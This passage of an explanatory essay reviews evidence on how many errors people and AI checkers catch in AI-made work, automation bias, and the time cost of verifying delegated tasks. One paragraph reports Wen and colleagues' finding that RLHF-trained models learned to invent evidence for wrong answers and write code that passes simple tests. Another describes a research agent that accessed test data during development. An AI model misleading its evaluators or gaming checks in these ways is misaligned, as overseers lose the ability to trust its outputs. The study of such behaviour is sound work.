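In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same errors because some errors are harder than others. Suppose half of the errors are easy, and each reviewer finds 90% of them, while the other half are hard, and each finds 30%. Each reviewer still finds 60% overall. But two reviewers both miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, which makes 25% altogether. A third reviewer lowers this to 17%, nearly three times the 6% that the simple formula gives. For two equally good reviewers, the share they both miss is

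m² + v

where m is the average chance of missing an error and v is the variance of that chance from one error to another. Here m is 0.4 and v is 0.09. If the two overlooked exactly the same errors, the second would add nothing, and both would miss 40%.

Bishop and McDaid's results show how large this overlap can be. They pooled the corrections of every possible group of three students and found that a group would have corrected 81% of the errors on average. Three students who each correct 58% would have reached 93% if their misses were unrelated. Only 12% of students corrected the formula with the faulty multiplication, so a group of three would fail to correct it about two times in three. A group would need about eighteen students to have a 90% chance of correcting it.

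Real groups do about as well as this calculation suggests. According to Bishop and McDaid, groups of three in Panko's 1999 experiment found 83% of the errors in a spreadsheet. Discussion turned up no new errors, so the whole gain came from pooling what members had already found alone. In *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), Panko calls cell-by-cell group inspection the only method that research has shown to work, though it still catches only about 80% of errors. Rates are similar in software inspection, where individuals find 40% to 60% of errors and groups find 70% to 80%.

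A second look by the same person has the same weakness. According to *Errors in visual search*, people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so they often find them on another look, but they tend to miss faint targets repeatedly. In a related experiment, *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people twice saw displays containing a clear target and a faint one. They missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance.

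Colleagues may also share blind spots because they have learned from one another. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, a study of Danish students, found that the students were worst at noticing the kinds of error most common in students' writing. This is probably because people stop recognizing errors they see every day. Similarly, if everyone at a consultancy leaves bad news out of summaries, reviewers there might not notice when it is missing.

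Giving the second reviewer a different job can therefore help. In an invented example, half of the errors in a summary are false statements and half are omissions. A reviewer who starts from the summary finds 80% of the false statements and 10% of the omissions, while one who starts from the export finds 40% and 70%. If the reviewers' misses are unrelated within each type of error, two who start from the summary would together miss about 42% of all the errors, and one of each would miss about 20%. Combining two methods has this advantage whenever they have different weaknesses.

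### From experiments to a manager's desk

A manager skimming a ten-slide deck will probably find a smaller share of the errors than the people in these experiments did. Most participants knew they were looking for errors, and the *BMJ*'s reviewers spent nearly two hours on each paper. The experiments behind Panko's figures for proofreading, software and spreadsheets all had people look at every word, statement or formula. If the errors in a deck are spread evenly, a manager who looks closely at a third of the figures and catches 60% of the errors in that third finds 20% of all the errors.

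Managers have some advantages over participants in experiments. A manager who knows the client may see at once that a sales figure is too high, while a participant has never heard of the company. Managers can also ask the author to explain a number, and they don't need to find every error. The professionals in Bishop and McDaid's experiment ignored misspellings because they thought them unimportant, and a manager might overlook five rounding errors but catch the one error that would change a decision.

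Whether reviewers know there are errors to find may matter less than one would expect. In the *BMJ*'s first experiment, one group of reviewers didn't know they were in a study, and the researchers found no significant differences between the groups. But those reviewers' job was still to find faults, whereas a manager who opens a deck ten minutes before a meeting mostly wants to know what it says.

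The size of the prevalence effect is harder to apply to office work. Most of the evidence comes from people who search hundreds of simple images for a single, well-defined target, while a slide deck can contain many kinds of error. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every image whether they had been right, which rarely happens in an office. They also found signs that small studies with striking results were overrepresented. The laboratory figures may therefore exaggerate how much rarity alone affects a manager. On the other hand, most experiments used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of images, and serious errors in a trusted colleague's work may be much rarer.

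For the consultancy's deck, the type of error probably matters more than any average rate. A manager has a good chance of noticing that a chart shows sales of $4.17 million but its title gives $4.77 million, since both numbers are on the same slide. But the deck contains no sign of the departing customer, so a manager is unlikely to find out by rereading it or passing it to a colleague who also reads only the deck.

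## How many errors reviewers find in work done by AI

Professionals who check AI-made work usually find between a quarter and a half of the errors researchers plant in it. People do about as badly on many kinds of human-written work, so these rates alone don't show that people review AI-made work less well. But the experiments used different documents and errors, and AI-made work lacks some of the clues reviewers normally rely on.

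### What reviewers catch

Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where doctors already review AI-drafted notes and letters. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some of which contained planted errors. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions. AI judges are much worse at catching omissions than false statements, but these physicians weren't, perhaps because they knew from experience what a safe reply should mention.

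Three clinicians did better in a small trial for *CARE* (2026), which describes a system that flags likely errors in medical summaries. Working without the system, they read each summary beside its source and found 50.4% of the omissions. Fox and colleagues consider this figure an optimistic upper bound.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors planted in the ratings and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. When most ratings are correct, false alarms can outnumber the errors caught, even at a 10% false-alarm rate. If 50 of 1,000 ratings were wrong, for example, these experts would catch 22 of them and dispute 95 correct ones, so fewer than one in five of their objections would be justified.

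Naturally occurring errors are harder to count than planted ones. Fox and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians reported errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer reported errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Either the clinicians missed most of the errors or the automated reviewer was too strict. Asking more clinicians may not settle which, because in another study ten clinicians agreed only weakly on whether an automated reviewer's objections were genuine (0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

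Review can also work well. *For the Record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One reason may be that speech-recognition errors are often easy to spot, as when a word makes no sense in its sentence. Language models rarely make that kind of mistake. In a simulation with newer systems, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft and still missed consequential errors.

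Data analysis is closer to most office work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues gave 20 designers, product managers, engineers and data scientists an exercise that a large US software company had used in hiring. Participants had 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, and the instructions said so.

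An agent left to itself tends to fill this gap by inventing a label for "likely to leave" from some of the variables, then using the same variables to predict the label, which is circular. The consultancy's agent would do this if it labelled every customer with fewer than three orders as "leaving" and then reported that the number of orders predicts who leaves. Such a model has an accuracy of about 90% or more but contains no information about real departures. Fifteen participants submitted a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw.

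Participants with more expertise tended to split the task into parts, question the assumptions and examine the agent's output critically. Novices more often copied the output and checked it only superficially. Participants who delegated more finished more of the task, but their solutions were more likely to be invalid. Those who trusted the agent felt more confident and satisfied, though their work was no better. Twenty people are too few for firm conclusions. They also had less time than job applicants, who had been given several days for the same exercise, so the experiment mainly shows what people leave unchecked when they are in a hurry.

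### Automation bias and polished text

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads people both to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the machine didn't flag. For example, a manager at the consultancy could run the summary through an AI checker, see no warnings, and conclude that nothing is missing.

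Effort partly explains why reviewers miss errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Checking a summary against a 40-page export can take hours, compared with the seconds needed to correct a label.

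Polish also makes errors harder to find. As Cunningham's model predicts, polish stops being a sign of quality once AI makes it easy to produce, so reviewers can no longer use typing errors, uneven formatting or vague passages to decide where to look. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that a language model's fluent explanations make its advice seem more credible.

Suppose a fifth of the reports that employees hand in are badly wrong, and 60% of these look sloppy, compared with 10% of the good ones. A manager who rereads only the sloppy reports rereads one in five, and these include 60% of the bad ones. If agents write the reports and all of them look tidy, the manager can only choose at random, and rereading one in five will cover just 20% of the bad ones, a third as many for the same review time.

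In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an early demonstration of over-reliance on AI, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, because the right answer depended on details in interview notes as well as on a spreadsheet. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. Newer AI models would probably solve that case. But participants in Ma and colleagues' study three years later had a much more capable agent, and most of those who finished a model still accepted the agent's plausible mistake.

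Training a model to produce answers that people approve of can make its wrong answers harder to spot. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models this way, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. The training did not make the answers more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 points for programming problems. The models had learned, without being asked to deceive anyone, to select or invent evidence for wrong answers and to write code that passed simple tests but was hard to read. Later experiments with rubrics found the same pattern when the approval came from an AI judge.

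Estimates of how often automation bias does harm vary widely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had pathology experts judge whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they gave up a correct judgment for a wrong one the AI suggested. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found such harm in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%) in a trial of AI-assisted lung diagnosis, while 477 diagnoses (9.1%) changed from wrong to right.

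Both percentages include all the cases in which the AI was right and could do no such harm, which lowers them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, looked at an AI system's answer with its sources, and then kept or changed their own. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 3% of all decisions. But when they had been right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). A firm that wants to know what will happen when its agent makes a mistake needs the 35% figure.

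The results also depend on who takes part in the experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did their usual kind of work. A partner who signs a report for a client of ten years is more like those experts, but may be closer to the novices in Ma and colleagues' study when reviewing an agent's statistical model.

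### Errors that a quick search would have found

In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented material.

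Damien Charlotin's database of AI hallucinations in legal filings had grown to 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better AI models and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. The recent figures may still rise, because he keeps finding decisions that courts issued earlier.

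Most of the 2,334 cases in the database involve people who represent themselves, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Those people had no trained reviewer, so most of the cases are not failures of professional review. Lawyers were trained to review the work themselves, but in the early cases they repeatedly said that they hadn't known an AI system could invent a case, or had thought of it as a legal database, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026).

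Looking up a case takes a minute or two, and a program can do it faster. These errors got through because nobody checked, not because a reviewer checked and missed them. The database can't be used to estimate how often that happens, since it contains only the fabrications that a court noticed. Court filings also have an opponent who gains by finding faults in them, while most office reports don't.

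Looking up every citation in a filing would miss some other legal errors, because the cited cases may all be real. Williams mentions a New York judge who said another major problem with AI-generated filings is that they ignore binding decisions of the state's own appeals court.

In a similar case in Australia, the government's employment department (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The report, which DEWR published on 4 July 2025, contained references to works that didn't exist, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*.

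Neither Deloitte nor its client, DEWR, noticed the errors before publication. An academic who worked on welfare noticed them and contacted a journalist, whose enquiry is among the emails DEWR later released. A newspaper reported the suspicions on 22 August, seven weeks after publication. Deloitte then admitted using generative AI (Willison, 2025), and a corrected version replaced the report in September. CFO Dive reported that the firm refunded more than A$97,000, which is about 22% of the contract's value.

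In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion," so the case is weak evidence about what careful reviewers miss. It shows that a firm with established review procedures can skip them, even on work it sells for hundreds of thousands of dollars. The academic probably had an advantage too, because someone who knows a field's literature can notice that a book doesn't exist without looking it up. But requiring someone to open every cited source would have stopped the false references here and in the New York brief.

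### Source links, warnings and deciding first

Links to sources make it faster to check what a document says. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians answered 70.8% of the questions correctly by themselves and 82.6% after seeing the AI's answer and its sources. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The links worked less well when the AI was wrong. The physicians judged for themselves whether each source supported the AI's answer. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they saw no support for the AI's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought a source supported it. These groups are small, and a physician who already found the AI's answer plausible may have read the source more generously. All the physicians saw sources, so the study can't show how they would have handled the same advice without them.

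It was generally sensible to trust supported answers. When most of the physicians who rated a question saw at least one supporting source, the AI was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But a reviewer who relies on such support will easily be misled in the remaining 7% of cases. For example, if a summary says that dealers like the new mower and links to a dealer who does, the reviewer has less reason to look for the eleven complaints about the battery.

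Explanations from AI have a mixed record for a similar reason. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. For example, a reader can check a growth rate of 6% if the explanation shows the two sales figures behind it, whereas three good reasons for moving salespeople to the western region only make that recommendation more persuasive. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when pictures showed them what the AI had based its advice on.

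Highlighting uncertain passages can direct a reviewer's attention, but whether this helps depends on what the highlighting measures. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested two versions on programmers. Highlighting the code people were most likely to need to edit helped them work faster and make more targeted changes. Highlighting the code to which the model had assigned the lowest probability when writing it brought no benefit. A low probability doesn't necessarily indicate an error, since the model may have been choosing between two good words, and it can also assign a high probability to a wrong number.

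Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study and the pathology experts all decided first, and some still gave up correct judgments after seeing the AI's answer. The method also takes a lot of time for long documents. A manager can estimate sales growth before opening the summary, but can't decide independently what the summary should contain without reading the export.

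### AI critics

A critic is an AI model that points out possible flaws for a person to check. In 2022, OpenAI trained one to criticise summaries, and people who saw its criticisms found about 50% more flaws (Saunders et al., *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*). Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find mistakes in computer code, using programs into which people had inserted bugs. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some false ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that weren't there.

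Newer critics can also examine how an agent did its work. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that saves every step, including its code, searches and intermediate results. A separate "audit agent" can search these records, trace a claim to the analysis behind it, and rerun that analysis. Scientists who worked with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as those who reviewed the research by hand.

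That ratio is much larger than in the OpenAI experiments, partly because the scientists without audit agents received only the paper and the code. A ratio also doesn't show how many errors remained, and it can be very large if people working by hand find almost nothing. The audit agents also found a mistake that nobody had planted, which is more persuasive evidence than the ratio. The research agent had gained access to test data while it was still developing a model, so the team went back to an earlier version and repeated the work.

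A record like this could show the consultancy that its agent never opened page 31. A manager can't learn that from the summary but can check a list of opened pages in seconds. The list wouldn't help if the agent opened the page and ignored the note.

Critics only help if people act on their warnings. In the *CARE* trial, the system flagged 56.7% of the omissions and the clinicians found another 22.3% themselves, for a total of 79%, compared with 50.4% for clinicians working alone. But this total counts every flagged omission as found, and the clinicians marked only 52.2% of the passages that the system flagged. If they marked correct flags at that rate, they would have noticed about 52% of the omissions in total, barely more than clinicians working alone. They probably marked correct flags more often than mistaken ones, so the true figure should lie between 52% and 79%. Each review had about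 25 flags, and a busy clinician may not have considered them all.

How seriously a reviewer takes warnings will also depend on how many are false. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested AI models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of the errors, but its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms (F1) was only 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. Limited access to commercial legal databases hurt the agents' performance, and a checker that can't find a real case may mistake it for an invented one.

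*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested a model that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. Researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported, and it found 60.0% of a separate set of planted mistakes. Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested several systems on 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30.

| AI checker | What it checked | Errors found | False alarms |
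|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as an agent (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) | Legal citations | 84.4% | About 59% of its warnings |
| *To Err Is Human* | Published AI papers | 60.0% | 16.8% of its warnings |
| Best system (Litvak) | Psychology papers | 71% | Not measured |
| Most sensitive method (Fox and colleagues) | Medical notes with planted omissions | 36.9% | 6.2% of complete notes |
| The same method (Fox and colleagues) | Notes by commercial AI scribes | 85.1% | 44.2% of notes with no known error |

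The last two rows show that a test can be a poor guide to how many false alarms a checker will raise in use. Fox and colleagues kept the same method and threshold, but the method raised seven times as many false alarms on notes from real products. It also found far more of the omissions. An office that installs a checker should therefore measure false alarms on its own documents before deciding which warnings people must follow up.

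The share of errors found also depends on the reviewer. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors planted in scientific papers, while two freely available models built for reviewing papers found less than 3% of all planted errors, including the blatant ones. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed AI-written drafts and could look up only a limited number of lines. With a single lookup, it picked the line containing the planted error 32% of the time, about twice as often as chance, so the planted errors probably looked somewhat suspicious.

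Several AI reviewers together find more errors than one does, even when the models are trained on similar data. In Litvak's test, all the systems combined found 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best system alone. This is evidence against Catalini and colleagues' assumption that AI checkers mostly miss the same errors, at least for errors in what a paper says. But the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper.

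### What a fair comparison would need

None of these experiments can show whether reviewers miss more errors in AI-made work than in human-made work of the same kind. To find out, researchers would have to give professionals both kinds of document, based on the same sources and containing the same errors. If the consultancy's AI-written summary leaves out the departing customer and gives one wrong growth rate, the human-written summary should too. Errors should also be equally frequent in both, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

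To separate the effect of reviewers' beliefs about the author from the effect of the text itself, researchers could tell half of each document's reviewers that a person wrote it and the other half that an AI model did. If reviewers miss more errors when they believe a model wrote the document, the cause is automation bias. If they miss more errors in AI-written text whatever they believe, the cause is something in the text, such as its fluency. Being told that a model wrote the document might also make reviewers more suspicious, leading them to find more errors.

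Comparing how many errors reviewers find in AI and human work only works if the reviewers can't guess which is which. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) describes a study in which university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written texts and 64% of human ones, little better than guessing. But in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared answers from an AI and from physicians to questions about medicines, evaluators spotted the AI's answers almost every time. The AI's answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians'. Researchers would therefore have to match the length and layout of the documents as well as the errors.

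Matching would remove one real difference, since people and models make different kinds of mistakes. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) finds that defects in their programs fall into different categories and in different proportions. A second part of the experiment should therefore use unaltered documents that a panel has already searched for every error, with plenty of time to do so. The panel will miss some, so the measured detection rates would be too high for both kinds of document.

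The experiment would be practical. Suppose reviewers find 50% of the errors in human-written documents and 40% in AI-written ones. If each document has eight errors, and a reviewer who misses one is somewhat more likely to miss the others, researchers would need roughly 115 reviews of each kind of document to detect the difference reliably. At an hour per review, both sets together would take one person about six weeks of full-time work. Separating the effect of the label from the effect of the text would take more reviews, especially if each accounts for only part of the ten-point difference.

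Firms could use the result to choose a remedy. If the label causes the problem, a firm could hide it or have reviewers decide before they see it. If fluent writing causes it, reviewers need a fixed list of things to look up, so that what they check doesn't depend on how well a document reads. If reviewers do worse only on the unaltered documents, the likely cause is the kind of mistake that models make, and firms could train reviewers on real examples from their own agents.

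## When checking costs more than it saves

Checking takes up some of the time an agent saves, and sometimes all of it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a formula for when delegation is worthwhile. Catalini and colleagues model the whole economy, but this formula covers one worker and one task, so a manager can apply it to a particular email or report.

### The cost of one delegated task

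On average, a task that a worker hands to an AI system and then checks costs

A + V + (1 − p) × f × W

- A is the cost of using the AI, such as the time it takes to write the prompt.
- V is the cost of checking the output.
- p is the share of outputs that are sound, so 1 − p is the share that are bad.
- f is the share of bad outputs that the check finds.
- W is the cost of doing the task by hand, which the worker still has to pay whenever the check finds a bad output.

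Delegation saves time if the total is less than W.

Suppose a report takes 60 minutes to write by hand and 2 minutes to prompt an agent to write. The agent's report is sound 80% of the time, and the reviewer finds 80% of the bad ones. Out of 100 reports, 20 are bad, and the reviewer finds 16 of them and rewrites them by hand, which adds an average of 9.6 minutes per report. Delegation therefore saves time if a check takes less than about 48 minutes, but four bad reports in every 100 still go out.

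The formula has no term for false alarms. If the reviewer also rejects one in ten sound reports, rewriting those adds 4.8 minutes on average, and the limit falls to about 44 minutes.

It also counts only time, so the harm from bad reports that are sent out needs a separate calculation. A 4% error rate is not a reason to avoid delegation if the employee would have got 5% of the reports wrong. But if the employee would have got only 1% wrong, and each error takes ten hours to fix, the extra errors add about 19 minutes of work per report, and a check has to take less than 29 minutes.

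The reviewer chooses how long to check, and Huang and colleagues assume that the reviewer finds fewer bad outputs with each further minute. In one version of their model, a reviewer who finds half of the bad outputs in the first 20 minutes finds half of the rest in the next 20, for a total of 75%. Accuracy also depends on how the reviewer spends the time. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an experiment in which adding deliberate friction to the review of AI-written text made people more accurate without taking them significantly longer.

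Karen Feigh, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, explains in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (republished by the Kansas Press Association, 2026) why reviewers find it hard to choose well. Writers usually know when their work is good enough, but reviewers don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. If they find one, they have to correct it and check again, and if they don't, the effort can feel wasted.

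### An email, a summary and a board deck

The table applies the formula to the invented consultancy's documents. The numbers are also invented, and times are in minutes. As in the formula, a person redoes every rejected document from scratch.

| Document | By hand | Prompting | Sound outputs | Checking | Bad outputs found | Redoing, on average | Time saved | Bad and sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
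| Email | 10 | 1 | 90% | 2 | 80% | 0.8 | 6 | 2% |
| Summary, export reread | 240 | 5 | 70% | 195 | 80% | 57.6 | −18 | 6% |
| Summary, quick check | 240 | 5 | 70% | 20 | 30% | 21.6 | 193 | 21% |
| Board deck | 480 | 20 | 50% | 90 | 60% | 144 | 226 | 20% |

Delegating the email saves more than half the time, but that is only six minutes. If the partner first has to spend seven minutes explaining to the agent why this client is nervous, it would be quicker to write the email without the agent.

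Reading the 40-page export takes three hours and writing the summary takes one. A reviewer who reads the export to look for omissions spends three of those four hours, so delegation loses 18 minutes. That loss depends on having to redo a rejected summary from scratch. If a reviewer who has just read the export needs only the hour of writing, delegation saves 26 minutes. Huang and colleagues allow for such partial repairs in an extension of their model.

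The quick check saves more than three hours, so it looks far better on a timesheet. But it also lets through 21% of the summaries with something wrong, such as a missing note about the largest customer.

The agent fails on the deck half of the time, but delegation still saves nearly four hours because decks take so long to make. However, one deck in five goes to the board with a serious fault. If the consultancy's own staff would have got one in twenty wrong, delegation does more harm than good once a faulty deck causes a loss worth more than about 23 hours of work. A board that leases a second warehouse because of a bad forecast could easily lose more than that.

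### Why a slightly better checker may delegate everything

*Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a model in which two workers with nearly the same ability to check delegated work can behave in opposite ways, one delegating every task and the other none. Each delegated task brings a given worker the same average gain or loss, and a small difference in ability can turn a loss into a gain, so a worker who gains by delegating one task gains by delegating all of them.

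In the example of the 60-minute report, a bad report might cause repairs and embarrassment equivalent to ten hours of work. The worker gets 5% of reports wrong by hand, so each one takes 60 minutes to write and adds 30 minutes of expected trouble, for a total of 90. Checking the agent's version takes 30 minutes. If the worker finds 60% of the bad reports, the total for delegation is about 91 minutes, so the worker writes every report by hand. A colleague who finds 62% would have a total of about 89 minutes and delegate every report.

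About 8% of the better checker's reports then go out with errors, compared with 5% for the colleague who writes them by hand. The checker still gains slightly overall because delegation saves about 21 minutes of work per report. The firm may not, since an error can harm it far more than it harms the employee. If the firm loses 50 hours to each error, it loses about 97 minutes per report to the extra errors.

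A better agent can have the same effect. Suppose a third worker finds only 30% of bad reports in half an hour of checking. If the agent is right 80% of the time, this worker does best to write reports by hand. If the agent improves to 86%, the worker does best to send its reports unchecked, and the share of bad reports rises from 5% to 14%. All three workers choose what is best for themselves, and none of them is lazy or overconfident.

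These sudden switches depend partly on assuming that all tasks are alike. Huang and colleagues found that the change becomes gradual if delegation gets more burdensome as a worker delegates more.

Huang and colleagues also apply the model to real data from one clinician who diagnosed 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. The clinician took 172.5 seconds per case alone and 116.8 seconds with the AI's output, a saving of about a third. But the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases when working alone and in only 15 with AI, while the AI by itself did so in 14. Using the model, they estimate that the clinician spent about 107 seconds per case checking and caught 9% of the AI's errors. The clinician's two-case drop with AI could easily be chance, and they present the exercise as an illustration, not a test of the model.

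### GDPval's estimate of the time saved

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark includes a similar calculation for a much wider range of work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 404 minutes on average to complete one of its public tasks. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, ignoring quality. They then added the 109 minutes experts took on average to review an output, and assumed that the expert would redo the task whenever the model's work wasn't better than a professional's.

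| Model | Share of outputs better than the professional's | Speed without review | Speed with one try, then redo | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

With GPT-5's speedup of 1.12, the expert would need about 360 minutes instead of 404, a saving of 11%. Asking GPT-5 again after each failure would raise the saving to 28%. With GPT-4o, repeated tries would more than double the time, because the expert has to review each one and seven in eight fail. GPT-5 would save somewhat more money than time, cutting costs by about 15% with one try and 39% with repeated tries.

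These figures were calculated from separate measurements, and nobody timed experts working this way. The calculation assumes reviewers find every bad output, which they don't, and leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. In other ways, it underestimates how much time the models save. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that an expert would improve the prompt after a failure and get faster at reviewing. An expert also wouldn't redo work that was usable but slightly worse than a colleague's. If experts redid only the share of GPT-5's losing work that graders called bad or catastrophic, they would work more than twice as fast as without AI.

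Better models save more time, but review time limits the savings. An agent that produced better work than the expert every time would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast if each output still took 109 minutes to review. To gain more, an office would have to review faster or review less.

The calculation also leaves out the time a firm would have spent reviewing the professional's own work. If a manager would have spent 20 minutes on an employee's 60-minute report anyway, the limit for checking the agent's version rises from 48 minutes to 68. In a similar debate among lawyers, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* rejects the claim that checking cancels out the value of AI in legal work. A reader replied that checking is part of a lawyer's job, but that invented material adds to that work, mainly in legal research. Both can be right, since a lawyer checks a junior colleague's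 argument but doesn't normally have to confirm that the cases exist.

### Measured gains and losses

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls the time spent making a draft trustworthy a "verification tax", in an op-ed that the Taipei Times (2026) and the Italian policy site Astrid carried. Frey's main example of a gain comes from a large field study of customer support, in which an AI assistant made workers about 14% more productive. Novices gained much more, and the most experienced workers gained little. Frey attributes the gain partly to the tasks being standardised, which makes their outputs easier to evaluate. Feigh also cites research that found productivity gains from generative AI in office work.

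In the best-known case, a randomised trial from 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Frey explains that they spent much of their time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Agents have become much better at programming since then, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about today's tools. But the programmers believed that AI had made them faster, which is still a reason to be careful with any survey that asks people how much time AI saves them.

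Frey's explanation fits these two studies, but the workers also differed in experience. The customer-support study found little benefit for its most experienced workers, and the programmers were all experienced and working on code they knew well. When an expert can do the task quickly, W in the formula is small, so there is less to gain from handing the task over, however long the check takes.

People also give up on AI when repairs take too long. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), based on interviews in Kenyan and Nigerian small businesses, describes how workers went from writing client messages to making AI drafts safe to send. It reports that the drafts often didn't fit the local context and that workers sometimes abandoned them. Someone who abandons a draft has spent time prompting and checking, and still has to do the work.

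Most of the recent figures on checking time come from companies that sell software or services to offices:

- Workday, which sells software for personnel departments, surveyed 3,200 employees in November 2025. According to Quartz, 85% said that AI saved them one to seven hours a week, but about 37% of the saving went on correcting or rewriting poor output.
- Zapier, which sells automation software, found that workers spent more than half a day a week cleaning up after AI, as ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’* reports. Even so, 92% said that AI made them more productive.
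- Glean, which sells AI tools for searching company documents, found that workers spent 6.4 hours a week on what it calls "botsitting". People Matters reports that supervising and correcting AI took 37% of the time workers spent with it, and using it to produce work took 36%.

Workday's survey implies a net gain. Someone who saves five hours and loses 37% of them to repairs is still more than three hours ahead. Glean's survey is harder to interpret. The Miami Herald summarises it as roughly an hour of repair for every hour of useful output, but this doesn't show whether AI saved time, because that depends on how long the work took before. Spending two hours with an agent saves time on a report that used to take five hours, but not on one that used to take an hour.

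None of the three surveys timed anyone, and the companies have an interest in the results. Zapier, for example, recommends better infrastructure for coordinating AI tools, which is close to what it sells. A vendor gains from reporting that AI saves time, and also from reporting a problem that its product might solve, so it is hard to tell whether the figures overstate or understate the time saved.

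The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* reports that in March 2026 the bank Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the whole economy. The work of checking AI output could explain this, but so could slow adoption or gains too small to show up in national statistics. Feigh concludes that the research shows only that drafting speed is an incomplete measure of productivity, not that there is a universal verification tax.

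### When the reader has to do the checking

A sender who skips the check leaves it to the recipient. In September 2025, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, in *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, popularised the word "workslop" for AI-made work that looks good but lacks substance. They argued that it "transfers the effort from creator to receiver" (quoted in Gizmodo).

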